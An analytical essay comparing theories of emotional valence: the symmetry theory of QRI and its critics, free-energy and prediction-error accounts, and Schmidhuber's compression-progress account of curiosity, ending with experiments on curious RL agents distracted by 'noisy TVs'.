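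The same shear turns a parallelogram that leans equally far to the left into a square. Suppose irritation matched that parallelogram. Before the shear, contentment has eight symmetries and irritation has two. Afterwards, contentment has two and irritation has eight. We have only changed how we represent the experiences, yet the theory now implies that irritation is more pleasant than contentment.

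Another commenter replied that an isomorphism preserves symmetries, because the axes of symmetry shear along with the shape. This is correct in one sense. Let $s$ be the shear and $g$ any symmetry of the square. The transformation $s \circ g \circ s^{-1}$ undoes the shear, applies $g$ and shears again. It leaves the parallelogram unchanged. There are eight such transformations, and they combine in the same way as the square's symmetries. But six of them change distances between points, so they are not rotations or reflections.

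The number of symmetries therefore depends on which features a transformation has to preserve. We can see this by counting the ways to rearrange the four corners:

| What a rearrangement must preserve | Square | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 |
| Which corners share a side | 8 | 8 |
| All distances between corners | 8 | 2 |
| A different colour at each corner | 1 | 1 |

If distances are a real feature of experience, the shear is not an isomorphism, and at most one of the two sets of shapes represents the experiences correctly. If distances are not a real feature, contentment and irritation both have eight symmetries however we draw them. The theory could be well defined either way, so the objection does not refute it. But we have to establish which features of experience are real before we can interpret a count of symmetries.

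Johnson expects a finished theory of consciousness to identify the mathematical space that experiences belong to. He thinks the right measure of symmetry should then be obvious, and he guesses that it will come from physics. He accepts that until then his theory is a formalism that depends on something that does not yet exist. Meanwhile he prefers to talk about measures of symmetry for graphs, since a graph assumes less structure than the spaces other theories use. This choice is cautious, but it can change how many symmetries an object has. In the table, ignoring distances and keeping only the links raises the parallelogram from two symmetries to eight.

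QRI instead proposes favouring the pair of functions whose $\mathcal{C}$, the step from brain recording to object, has the shortest description. This would rule out very contrived objects. But a shear takes only a few symbols to write down, so two mappings that differ by a shear have descriptions of almost the same length, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

The proposal also counts only the length of $\mathcal{C}$. The shortest possible $\mathcal{C}$ copies the recording unchanged and leaves all the processing to the interpreter $\mathcal{I}$. Valence would then be the symmetry of the raw recording, which QRI does not believe. Minimising the combined length of the two functions would be better, but nobody has a pair that works.

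QRI adds that plausible candidates for the object are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry. It gives no argument for this, and in the example above a simple change of coordinates reverses the ranking of two experiences. Neither Johnson's answer nor QRI's lets anyone today work out from two recordings which person feels better. When QRI makes predictions, it assumes that symmetry in something measurable, such as music or brain rhythms, carries over to the object.

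In *A review of Principia Qualia*, Taylor argues that correlations between symmetrical brain states and feelings tell us little without a wider theory of consciousness that connects the levels of description. This is too pessimistic, because a measure of brain rhythms that reliably tracked how people felt would be valuable even if no one could explain it, just as thermometers were useful before people knew what heat was. But such a measure would only support a claim about human brains, and Johnson's claim is about every conscious being.

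### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, doubts that any of these measures has much to do with valence. He knows of no non-trivial symmetries of the brain. A front-to-back reflection, for example, would swap the frontal lobe with the visual areas at the back, two regions with different connections and functions. He can't think of any symmetries of experiences either. He jokingly asks whether a mind absorbed in cucumber sandwiches is symmetrical under a transformation that swaps the concepts of rain and snow.

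Johnson replied that his theory is about the mathematical representation of an experience, not patterns in the brain. That answers the objection about the frontal lobe but not the one about the sandwiches. In ordinary experience nearly every part has its own character, like the differently coloured corners in the table, and any rearrangement changes something. Swapping rain and snow leaves the experience unchanged, but only because neither is in it. If such swaps counted, the symmetry of an experience would grow with the number of things a person was not thinking about.

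Byrnes would call compressibility in the brain "redundancy". Brains store information in more than one place, so the death of a neuron does not make someone forget their own name. A hard drive can also give up capacity for safety in this way, and Byrnes sees no connection between this and feeling good. If compressibility refers to the experience instead, he has a counterexample. A person who can think of nothing except a badly hurting toe has a horrible experience that contains little information. This example fits Johnson's own view that extreme pain is sparse.

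Byrnes makes a similar point about Smolensky's notion of harmony, which Johnson had cited as a hint. When Byrnes tries to imagine a stationary falling rock, he fails because the parts of the image contradict each other. He doesn't suffer, though, and even finds it quite fun. He thinks the opposite of this sort of harmony is closer to confusion than to suffering.

Byrnes's worry that waves and symmetries carry too little information is a weaker objection. He based it on the fact that people can tell whether they are suffering from a sore finger, a lack of air or guilt, but a theory of valence only has to explain how bad the suffering is. Another commenter suggested that the brain might represent how bad something is separately from what is wrong, and that a single number might be enough to represent how bad it is. Byrnes said he believed this himself.

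#### The video game and the viscous fluid

Byrnes's main objection is that valence depends on what signals do. Brains evolved to make decisions that help an animal survive, and he expects suffering to be part of those calculations. He compares the symmetry theory to a claim that, when a computer runs a Super Mario game, long runs of ones and zeros in its memory mean Mario is doing well and rapid alternation means he is doing badly. Byrnes says this could conceivably be true, but it would be a coincidence and wouldn't explain why Mario was doing well or badly.

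A bit's significance depends on how the program uses it. One group of bits might record how many lives Mario has left. A programmer could store the same information in an order that removed the long runs, and the game would play exactly as before.

Johnson agreed about the game but thinks brains may be different. If a brain computes by settling into harmonious states, its large-scale structure could reveal how well things are going. Another commenter suggested viscosity as a better comparison, because it depends on a fluid's overall structure and it would be odd to object that no single molecule has access to it.

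The comparison with viscosity shows that a property of the whole can be real and can matter. But viscosity just is resistance to flow, and physicists can explain how forces between molecules make honey pour slowly. There is no similar account of how symmetry makes someone pull a hand away from a stove or complain about a headache. Byrnes raises this problem for both the effects and the causes of pain. Pain affects what people do and say, so the overall pattern has to influence particular neurons, although one neuron gets very little information about the whole brain. An injury begins with signals in particular nerves, which somehow have to disturb the overall pattern in a systematic way.

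Johnson suggests that the brain might seek symmetry at every scale, from small regions to the whole, so that information could pass between scales. He also compares the brain to a spider's web. When a fly lands, it disturbs the regular web, and the spider can tell from the vibrations where the fly is. A break in a pattern could therefore carry information about its source. But Johnson has not identified what in the brain would respond to such breaks as the spider responds to vibrations.

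Byrnes prefers to look for a signal whose effects match those of pleasure, such as making an animal more likely to repeat what it did. He thinks a dopamine signal from the midbrain conveys to the cortex how good or bad things are. A difficulty for this view is that rats with almost no dopamine still react normally to sugar. Johnson objects to explanations of this kind in general because, even if a brain region is a pleasure centre, we can still ask what makes it one. Byrnes would answer that a region qualifies if it causes all the usual effects of pleasure by a mechanism we understand.

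The main disagreement between Johnson and Byrnes is that Johnson wants to know what pleasure is, apart from anything it does, while Byrnes doubts there is anything further to find. If Johnson is right, pleasure could occur without its usual causes, and those causes could occur without pleasure. In the QRI talk, Gómez-Emilsson describes pleasure centres as tuning knobs that help the whole brain synchronise. He predicts that activating them will not feel good if something blocks the large-scale harmony, and that inducing the harmony without them will feel good. These are good predictions because a theory that located pleasure in the centres' own signals would give no reason to expect either result. Testing them would require a measure of harmony that both sides accepted in advance.

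### Why perfect order is boring

A more familiar objection is that perfect order is dull. An octave on the piano is about as consonant as two different notes can be, but hearing one repeated for an hour would be tedious. Similarly, a blank wall has more symmetries than a cathedral but is less interesting to look at.

Johnson proposes that boredom evolved to stop animals from getting stuck in pleasure. An animal that could make itself happy by staring at a regular pattern might keep staring until it starved. He suggests that boredom begins when the brain registers unusually few differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Music with syncopated rhythms, or with small imperfections in a singer's voice, stays enjoyable for longer because the variation delays boredom. Gómez-Emilsson adds that when the brain detects that it is no longer learning, it introduces dissonance and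 the person moves on. By the hundredth hearing, the experience of an octave is no longer symmetrical, even though the octave itself still is.

The evolutionary part of the boredom explanation is plausible, because an animal that never tired of its pleasures would probably leave few descendants. But the explanation can fit almost any result, since a defender of the theory can count a pleasant regular pattern as support and attribute a dull one to boredom. Testing the idea would require a way to detect boredom that doesn't rely on how pleasant the experience is.

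The idea implies that very regular things should feel best at first and get worse as boredom builds up. Gómez-Emilsson accepts this for sound, and says that symmetry and pleasantness are very strongly related on a first hearing. But a blank wall is not delightful at first glance. QRI could fairly reply that seeing a wall need not produce a symmetrical experience, but it then can't use the appeal of symmetrical buildings as evidence without explaining how they differ from the wall.

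Meditation may fit the theory better. QRI notes that people who simply observe their breath can feel deeply fulfilled. If boredom normally spoils monotonous experiences and meditation weakens boredom, then long attention to something very regular should become pleasant, as some meditators report. But these reports also fit the view that giving up striving feels good. A clearer test would be to reduce boredom in people with no meditation training, perhaps with a drug, and see whether they come to enjoy a repeated octave.

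Theories that tie pleasure to learning can explain why the octave gets dull without adding a separate mechanism that interrupts the pleasure. Johnson uses prediction errors only to explain when boredom starts, but other theories use them to help explain pleasure itself.

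## Prediction error: whether a predictable world feels good

A prediction error is the mismatch between what a brain expects and what it receives. Many neuroscientists think that brains constantly work to reduce these errors, which suggests that a predictable world might feel good. Johnson was encouraged by two such theories, Paul Smolensky's account of harmony and Karl Friston's account of free energy, because both seem to describe a brain that seeks simplicity. Neither was originally a theory of pleasure, but other researchers have since built theories of pleasure on Friston's work.

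### Computational harmony

Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, studied networks of simple units joined by connections. A positive connection means that two units support each other, and a negative connection means that they conflict. Harmony measures how well the units that are active at a given moment fit these connections:

$$H = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i\,a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$. Suppose a network has units for "barking", "dog" and "cat". The connection strength is 2 between barking and dog, −2 between barking and cat, and −3 between dog and cat. A sound switches on the barking unit. If the dog unit comes on too, harmony is 2. If the cat unit comes on instead, harmony is −2, and if both come on, it is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3. A network that settles into its most harmonious state will therefore classify the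 sound as a dog's.

Johnson reads Smolensky's work on language as evidence that the brain succeeds by finding simple interpretations and avoiding needless complexity. He tentatively suggests that the simplicity might correspond to pleasure and the complexity to pain.

But a state can have high harmony without being simple, because harmony measures fit with the network's connections, and those connections can favour very intricate things. The simplest state has every unit off, and its harmony is zero, which is less than the harmony of hearing a dog. A network that has learned what a cathedral looks like could have more harmony when it represents every buttress than when it represents a blank wall.

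The formula also gives no reason to think that harmony is felt. Doubling the strength of every connection in a network doubles the harmony of every state, but the same state still has the most. If harmony were pleasure, the network with doubled connections would feel twice as much pleasure while reaching the same conclusions. The formula also applies to a few numbers in a spreadsheet. To get a theory of valence from it, Johnson would need to say which networks have experiences and why their harmony is pleasant.

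### Free energy as complexity minus accuracy

A brain cannot easily calculate how surprising its sensations are, in Shannon's sense, because it would have to consider every possible cause of them. Friston proposes that the brain instead reduces free energy, an upper bound on surprise, by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it senses.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, explain that free energy equals complexity minus accuracy. In symbols,

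$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log_2 p(o|s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where $o$ is what the agent senses, $s$ is a possible cause, $p(s)$ is how likely the agent thought that cause beforehand, and $q(s)$ is how likely it thinks the cause now. Complexity is the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones. Accuracy is how strongly the new beliefs would have led the agent to expect the sensation. It is never above zero when the sensation is one of a list of possible events, and it reaches zero if the beliefs made the sensation certain.

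Suppose a woman hears a crash in her kitchen at night. Beforehand she thought there was a 1/2 chance that her cat was in there and a 1/64 chance that a burglar was. The cat would cause a crash with probability 1/4 and the burglar with probability 1/2. If she settles firmly on one explanation, the figures in bits are:

| Explanation | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | 1 | −2 | 3 |
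| A burglar | 6 | −1 | 7 |

A burglar would explain the crash slightly better, but concluding that there was one requires a much larger change in belief. If nothing else could have caused the crash, its actual surprise is about 2.9 bits, just below the free energy of the explanation with the lower free energy.

Free energy is linked to simplicity through its complexity term. When someone settles on a single explanation, free energy is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to state the sensation given that explanation. Lower free energy therefore means a shorter description. But the length depends on what the agent already believed, so low free energy does not require a simple world or a symmetrical experience. A botanist who recognises two hundred species in a familiar greenhouse may have very detailed beliefs but hardly change them, in which case the complexity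 term is close to zero.

### The dark room problem

If animals try to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an agent has no model of the world, and a sensation is surprising exactly when it is rare, the agent should block out its senses or go wherever there is least to sense. If the agent can have any model, some model will always make the dark room surprising, but then the claim that animals avoid surprise seems true by definition.

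Friston accepts that surprise depends on a model. He distinguishes $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensations themselves, from $H(s|m)$, their average surprise for an agent with model $m$. For example, suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/1,024 to an hour of darkness and silence, and a little under 1/8 to each of eight ordinary kinds of hour. The sensations in a dark room have no entropy, since every hour is the same, but each hour there carries ten bits of surprise. An ordinary hour outside carries about three, so an animal that avoids surprise will leave the room. Friston adds that some animals do live in the dark, because they evolved in caves and their models predict darkness.

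The usual explanation for why an animal doesn't just learn to expect the dark and stay there is that biological drives act as fixed predictions, as Scott Alexander describes in a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. You "predict" that you will be well fed, so hunger is an error, and you leave the dark room to eat. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors (2022), in *Preferences need inferences*, similarly argue that evolution gives animals firm expectations about such things as blood sugar and temperature. These expectations resist contrary evidence, so a cold animal looks for warmth instead of learning to expect cold.

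We can test this answer by adding food, water and heating to the room. The body's expectations are now met, and after a week nothing in the room is unexpected, but most people would still want to leave. Friston could say that people also expect variety, or expect to learn things at a certain rate. Van de Cruys and colleagues revive such a proposal by the psychologist Paul McReynolds, who argued from animal research that animals try to maintain the rate at which they are used to making sense of new things.

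Some evidence for such an appetite does not depend on the theory. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between tasks of different difficulty. People tended to choose tasks of intermediate difficulty, where they were least sure of the result, even though they gained nothing by winning. These experiments provide evidence about what interests people, but they don't show whether people enjoyed the tasks.

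So people may really expect variety, but we learned this by watching them rather than by deriving it from the principle. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, worries that the principle fits so many ways of life that most of the explanation of any particular mind must come from elsewhere. Friston admits that his answer is circular and compares it to natural selection, in which creatures exist because they are well adapted and we call them well adapted because they exist. That is a reasonable defence of a general framework, because biologists can still discover how particular adaptations work.

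It is a less satisfactory basis for a theory of valence. If we can only infer what an animal expects from what it seeks, then "expected states feel good" means little more than "animals seek what feels good". In many cases, what people ordinarily expect also doesn't match what feels good. Someone with chronic back pain may correctly predict every morning that getting up will hurt, but this does not make the pain more pleasant. Friston could reply that the body has a deeper expectation of being undamaged, which years of pain do not revise. But then a predictable life need not feel good, and how it feels depends on which expectations stay fixed despite experience.

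### Whether jhana answers the problem

Gómez-Emilsson, as Alexander reported in 2021, replies instead that sitting in a dark room is wonderful for people who know how. His evidence is jhana, a family of blissful states that Buddhist meditators enter by concentrating on one thing, such as the breath, and ignoring everything else. Serious meditators told Alexander that people can reach these states after a few months of careful practice. They thought the regularity of the object had something to do with the bliss.

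On this view, a metronome bores us only because we can't concentrate on it hard enough. Gómez-Emilsson says he has managed to concentrate on something as plain as a metronome and found it more blissful than a symphony. Another meditator told Alexander that metronomes can be pretty blissful, but silence is best.

Gómez-Emilsson agrees with Friston that a dark room is surprising at first. In his Qualia Computing post, he writes that the room causes massive prediction errors because our model of the world doesn't include being there, and that these errors feel bad because they produce dissonance in the experience. Once a meditator comes to expect the room, the dissonance goes away and the room eventually feels great.

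Reports of pleasure during meditation don't explain why animals leave dark rooms, but they are useful as evidence about pleasure. If they are accurate, an experience can be extremely pleasant with almost nothing new in it, and theories on which pleasure requires stimulation are wrong.

However, the reports come from a selected group, since people who find silence tedious probably give up before they reach jhana. It is also unclear how empty these states are. The Buddhist text that Alexander quotes describes the first jhana as "accompanied by thought and examination", and attributes its happiness to seclusion from sensual pleasures. Alexander guesses that "sensual pleasures" might mean all stimuli. If the phrase has its usual meaning, relief from striving could again explain the happiness.

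Jhana is also weak evidence for symmetry over low prediction error. As a meditator settles, errors presumably become smaller and the experience becomes more regular, so both theories predict bliss. Both would also lead us to expect regular brain activity, so the brain recordings of jhana that Gómez-Emilsson cites don't favour either one. Jhana is harder to reconcile with a theory on which people feel good only while their errors are getting smaller, because a meditator who stayed blissful after the errors stopped shrinking would be a counterexample.

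### Pleasure as a fall in free energy

*Metacognitive Feelings* describes two families of predictive theories of emotion. One concerns how the brain predicts and regulates bodily processes such as heartbeat and breathing. The other concerns how prediction errors change over time, and it includes the most precise proposals about valence.

Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

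$$\text{valence}(t) = -\frac{dF(t)}{dt}$$

On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, falling free energy is pleasant, rising free energy is unpleasant, and constant free energy is neutral, however high or low it is. Suppose one agent's free energy falls from 10 to 6 over five minutes while another's stays at 2. The first agent feels good and the second feels neither good nor bad, even though the second's free energy is lower throughout.

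They also use the second derivative, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, to distinguish several emotions. A fall that gets faster is hope, and a fall that gets slower is happiness. The first agent's five minutes might go like this, if its free energy had been steady at 10 before:

| Minute | Free energy at the end | Fall during the minute | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | hope |
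| 2 | 8.5 | 1.0 | hope |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.5 | hope |
| 4 | 6.3 | 0.7 | happiness |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.3 | happiness |

When free energy rises faster and faster, the emotion is fear. When it is still rising but slowing down, the emotion is unhappiness. Relief occurs when free energy stops rising and begins to fall, and disappointment occurs when it stops falling and begins to rise.

The definition fits some ordinary pleasures well. Joffily and Coricelli mention jokes, which start with something incongruous and are most enjoyable at the moment we get them. It also fits routines. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) observes that habits usually bring no great pleasure, although being unable to carry them out can be upsetting. If low prediction error were pleasant in itself, a routine such as brushing your teeth would be very enjoyable.

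But the definition has an awkward consequence. If we add up an agent's valence from time $0$ to time $T$, we get

$$\int_0^T -\frac{dF}{dt}\,dt = F(0) - F(T).$$

Total valence depends only on where free energy starts and finishes. If the first agent goes back up from 6 to 10, the unpleasantness of the rise cancels the pleasantness of the fall. A wonderful decade and a miserable one would have the same total if they began and ended at the same level of free energy. Joffily and Coricelli don't propose adding up valence this way, and they could avoid the result by giving falls more weight than rises. Under the definition as it stands, though, a life could hardly be pleasant on the whole, because free energy can't keep falling forever.

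Van de Cruys suggests that people also form expectations about how quickly their errors will shrink, and that intense emotions occur when errors shrink faster or slower than expected. The first agent might be disappointed when its error fell by 4 if it had expected a fall of 6. This addition would help because the pleasures and pains need not cancel, and a person who regularly made more progress than they expected could have a pleasant life.

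Mood may work similarly. *How mood tunes prediction* attributes our overall sense of how things are to expectations about how free energy is likely to change. That could explain why someone can be cheerful on a quiet afternoon when nothing is improving. It might also explain jhana, but only if a meditator in a stable state still expects free energy to fall.

#### The simulated gambler

Joffily and Coricelli tested their idea on simulated agents. Each agent watched 320 results from a slot machine that paid either one dollar or nothing, and tried to estimate the chance of a payout. The chance was 0.5 for the first 100 results. It then switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 results. Finally, the agent saw the first 100 results again.

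One agent explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, while the other used valence. When the second agent's free energy rose, it became less certain of its beliefs and learned faster. Falling free energy had the opposite effect. With this signal off and a separate mood setting at zero, the agent settled on an estimate of 0.5 and did not track the switches. With both on, it tracked them closely, using a simpler model than the first agent needed. It did this best with its mood slightly negative, because a negative mood made it give more weight to recent results.

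The researchers also ran the simulation 100 times with new results from the machine. In the changeable stage, the agent's average uncertainty was 1.07 after hope or fear and 0.69 after happiness or unhappiness. This matches the philosophical view that people hope for or fear things they are unsure about. The match is interesting because the emotions were defined only by changes in free energy.

The simulation shows that a signal of this kind could be useful for learning. It doesn't show that the signal is pleasure, and one feature of the simulation suggests that it isn't. The agent has no preference for a dollar over nothing. After a run of losses, an unexpected win would raise its free energy and so count as unpleasant, while another loss, being predictable, could count as pleasant. Real gamblers feel the reverse. We could give the agent a firm expectation of winning, as Friston would, but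 then winning would be pleasant because of that expectation.

### Valence as confidence about what to do

*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory that accounts better for pleasant surprises. In this theory, valence follows changes in an agent's confidence in its actions. An agent that chooses between plans can also estimate how reliable its choices are, and it feels better when that estimate rises and worse when it falls.

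Suppose a hiker lost in fog comes across a signpost. Because she wasn't expecting it, her free energy may rise for a moment, but she now knows which way to go. Under Joffily and Coricelli's definition, that moment would be unpleasant, whereas a theory based on confidence allows it to be pleasant straight away. The confidence theory also fits the misery of someone who no longer believes anything they do will help.

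A person can become more confident about what to do and still feel terrible. For example, a man trapped in a burning building may become certain that his only chance is to jump. Hesp and colleagues could answer that he has lost confidence in reaching a good outcome, which seems right. But that brings back the question of what makes an outcome good for him. In a theory of this kind, the modeller specifies the agent's preferences as states it expects to reach. The theory can therefore describe how feelings respond to progress, but it doesn't explain why burns hurt.

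### What people enjoy

Some evidence from people suggests that progress matters. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dubey and colleagues, which found that people have "aha" moments when they solve a problem faster than they expected. This fits the idea that we compare our rate of progress with an expected rate. If only the final level of understanding mattered, a solution should feel equally good whether it came as quickly as expected or faster.

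Research on spoilers points the other way. If we enjoy stories because they resolve our uncertainty, we should enjoy them much less when we already know the ending. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, experiments by Leavitt and Christenfeld in 2011 found that spoilers do not substantially reduce enjoyment. People also reread favourite books. The finding does not refute the theory, because a reader who knows who the murderer is may still be uncertain about many smaller things, such as the next line of dialogue. But it suggests that the large, obvious uncertainties matter less than the theory implies.

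Taste is a harder test because it involves little learning. Barrett (2022), in *Imaginative Culture and the Enriched Nature of Positive Experience*, discusses how chocolate becomes unpleasant when someone eats too much of it. The taste of the twentieth piece is more predictable than that of the first, yet it feels worse. A predictive theorist can say that the stomach is now fuller than the body expects, and that errors about the body outweigh any gain in predicting the taste. This is plausible, but then how well the person predicts the taste doesn't explain why the chocolate became unpleasant. The first piece is a problem too, because it can be pleasant without any prediction error, like the apple in Carruthers's example.

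### Why the symmetry theory looks below prediction

Gómez-Emilsson thinks these theories explain valence at the wrong level. We can describe a calculation by the problem it solves, the steps it follows, or the physical process that carries them out. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 7 and 5, but one does it with beads and the other with circuits. "Reducing prediction error" describes the problem a brain solves, whereas the symmetry theory places valence in the physical process, which Gómez-Emilsson calls the implementation level.

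On his account, prediction errors feel bad because human brains are built so that errors cause dissonance. Very complicated internal representations also cause dissonance, so a good, simple model of the world tends to feel pleasant. Evolution used valence in this way to steer the brain towards better predictions. But the link between prediction and pleasure could fail in a damaged brain or an unusual state of consciousness, and pleasure should then track harmony rather than prediction. He thinks this already happens with some drugs, which let people feel wonderful while making "tons of prediction errors".

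He also argues that the brain builds its representations from patterns of resonance, so a pattern that is easy to compress in some other way should give no pleasure. His example is the prime numbers. A short program can list them, but he expects nobody to find a display of them pleasant to look at.

The claim about drugs would be strong evidence if someone had measured the errors. A person who sees the walls breathing is wrong about the walls, but the errors in Friston's theory are mismatches between the brain's predictions and its input. A drug might reduce those mismatches by making the brain give less weight to its input. On Joffily and Coricelli's account, a person can also feel pleasure despite many errors, as long as the errors are shrinking.

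Gómez-Emilsson's account is also very flexible. He says that prediction errors feel bad when they cause dissonance, but that they also add energy to an experience, which can lead to pleasant resonance, as when someone enjoys eating hot peppers. Until researchers agree on a measure of dissonance, we cannot use the theory to predict whether an error will make an experience better or worse. The predictive theories are easier to test, because an experimenter can control what people expect and then ask how they feel.

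There is still good reason to think that valence requires more than prediction. If valence were simply falling free energy, the simulated gambler would have felt hundreds of small pleasures and pains. Joffily and Coricelli do not claim that it felt anything, and most people would doubt that it did. Gómez-Emilsson thinks digital computers cannot be conscious, so for him no calculation of this kind could be enough to produce pleasure or pain. Anyone who agrees that the gambler felt nothing must think it lacked something, but that may have been consciousness in general, with no special role for symmetry.

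Barrett is also dissatisfied with most scientific theories of pleasure, which he says explain why we enjoy particular things but not what enjoyment is. But his answer is nearly the opposite of Johnson's. He proposes that good feeling is an enrichment of experience as a whole, and that an experience becomes more pleasant as it becomes more differentiated. A listener absorbed in the nuances of a musical performance would then feel good because the experience contains so many distinctions, whereas Johnson would look for the symmetry that unites them.

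## Compression progress: reward for finding a simpler description

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, gives both complexity and simplicity a role, unlike Barrett and Johnson. In his theory, an observer gets a reward for finding a simple description of something that had seemed complicated.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes an imagined agent that stores everything it has sensed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. To do this, the agent has to get better at prediction. Suppose a listener gives the next note of a tune a probability of 1/8. An efficient code then needs three bits to record the note. If she learns the style and the probability rises to 1/2, the code needs only one bit, which saves 200 bits over a hundred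 such notes.

### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber distinguishes how beautiful something is to an observer from how interesting it is. It is more beautiful the more briefly the observer can encode it, and more interesting the faster that encoding is getting shorter. Let $L_t(x)$ be the number of bits the observer needs at time $t$ to describe some data $x$. We can then write beauty as $B_t(x) = -L_t(x)$, and interestingness is the change in beauty from one time step to the next:

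$$I_{t+1}(x) = B_{t+1}(x) - B_t(x) = L_t(x) - L_{t+1}(x).$$

The reward for curiosity is $I$, the number of bits saved.

Suppose a woman keeps a record of the water level in a harbour, and it takes 1,000 bits to store. She notices that high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, which reduces the record to 600 bits. Then she notices that the tides get larger and smaller over a fortnight, which reduces it to 300. The remaining variation comes from the weather, and she never finds a pattern in it. We can compare her record with a list of coin flips and with the water level in a dry dock, which is always zero:

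| Data | Bits at first | After one step | After two | After three | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 400, 300, 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dry dock | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

The theory therefore explains why static is as boring as a blank wall, since static contains many bits but can't be compressed. It also explains why the harbour record eventually gets boring.

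The harbour record gives a total reward of 700, which is the length of its first description minus the length of its last. The last description can't be shorter than the shortest possible one. So something can give a large reward only if it seems complicated at first and turns out to be simple.

Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence had a similar problem, because free energy can't keep falling forever. Schmidhuber avoids it by comparing the old and new encodings of the same data. Suppose the woman starts a record of a second harbour, which adds 1,000 bits to the 300 she already has. If she then finds a pattern that reduces the total from 1,300 to 1,100, her reward is 200, even though she has 800 more bits to store than before. New data don't reduce her reward, so her rewards can keep adding up as long as there is something left to learn.

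The description has to include both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Otherwise an observer could memorise 1,000 coin flips, refer to them as "those flips", and claim to have saved nearly 1,000 bits.

#### Faces, songs and familiar beauty

The claim about beauty applies only to things that the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces or two proofs. Without this restriction, the claim would imply that a blank sheet of paper is more beautiful than any drawing. But the restriction also makes the claim harder to test, because a defender can respond to a counterexample by saying that the two things weren't comparable.

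Schmidhuber supports the claim with his own drawings. One shows a woman's face whose main features follow lines from three simple grids, and he reports that some people find it beautiful. This is weak evidence. He says hundreds of his earlier attempts to match a pretty face to a simple geometry failed, which suggests that simple geometry is rarely enough to make a face pretty. A better test would be to have people rate many faces whose descriptions differ in length.

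Schmidhuber's musical examples are more convincing. A listener choosing a song will probably avoid one she has just heard ten times in a row, or one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. She will do better with a partly familiar song that has patterns she hasn't noticed yet. He adds that Schoenberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied it, as we would expect if they can find regularities that others miss. But people who already like such music are also more likely to study it.

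In Schmidhuber's theory, an observer who has learned all the regularities of something, such as a face, may still find it beautiful but no longer finds it interesting. If only compression progress is rewarding, a man who has looked at the same beautiful valley for thirty years should get no pleasure from the view. If he still enjoys it, then either he is still learning from it, which seems unlikely, or pleasure can depend on how simply he can describe the view as well as on finding a simpler description.

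### Curious machines and the screen of noise

Computer scientists have used rewards like these for over thirty years, usually to make an artificial agent explore when other rewards are rare. Schmidhuber's first version rewarded an agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. But an agent with this reward may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture and its errors never shrink. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement in the agent's predictions instead.

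*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as the first proposed solution to the problem and recounts several later ones. One counts only errors about things the agent can affect. This helps with a television that the agent can't control, but it fails if the agent has the remote, because its button presses cause the unpredictable pictures. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned much more slowly with the television, although some eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

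Rewarding improvement sounds like a complete answer, but it is difficult to measure improvement from a single observation. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the other half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half, and averaged the results over five runs:

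| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Current error minus estimated unavoidable error | 1.86 |

A model that guesses one half for every pixel has an error of about 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Rewarding improvement prevented this, but the agent still did worse than one that wandered at random. Bhaskara and Wang think a single observation gives too noisy an estimate of what the model can eventually learn. Updating on a random pattern also makes the model slightly better at predicting that same pattern, so the noise can keep producing a little reward, as with the memorised coin flips.

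Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell once the model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is the current error minus this estimate. For the harbour record, this reward would be 700, 300 and 0, while compression progress gives 400, 300 and 0. The first reward is 700 because the observer could still save that many bits, despite having saved none yet. This reward directs exploration well, but it seems closer to interest than to the pleasure of having understood something.

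Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also use a second network, but it predicts how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference between this predicted error and the current one. They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds it explored. In one version of the task, an extra action hid the car's true state and produced random numbers instead. Without this action, the agent covered 77 per cent of the range, and several rival methods covered about 90. With it, the agent covered 67 per cent, more than any rival. A method based only on what the agent can affect fell from 91 to 13 per cent, as the remote control example would lead us to expect.

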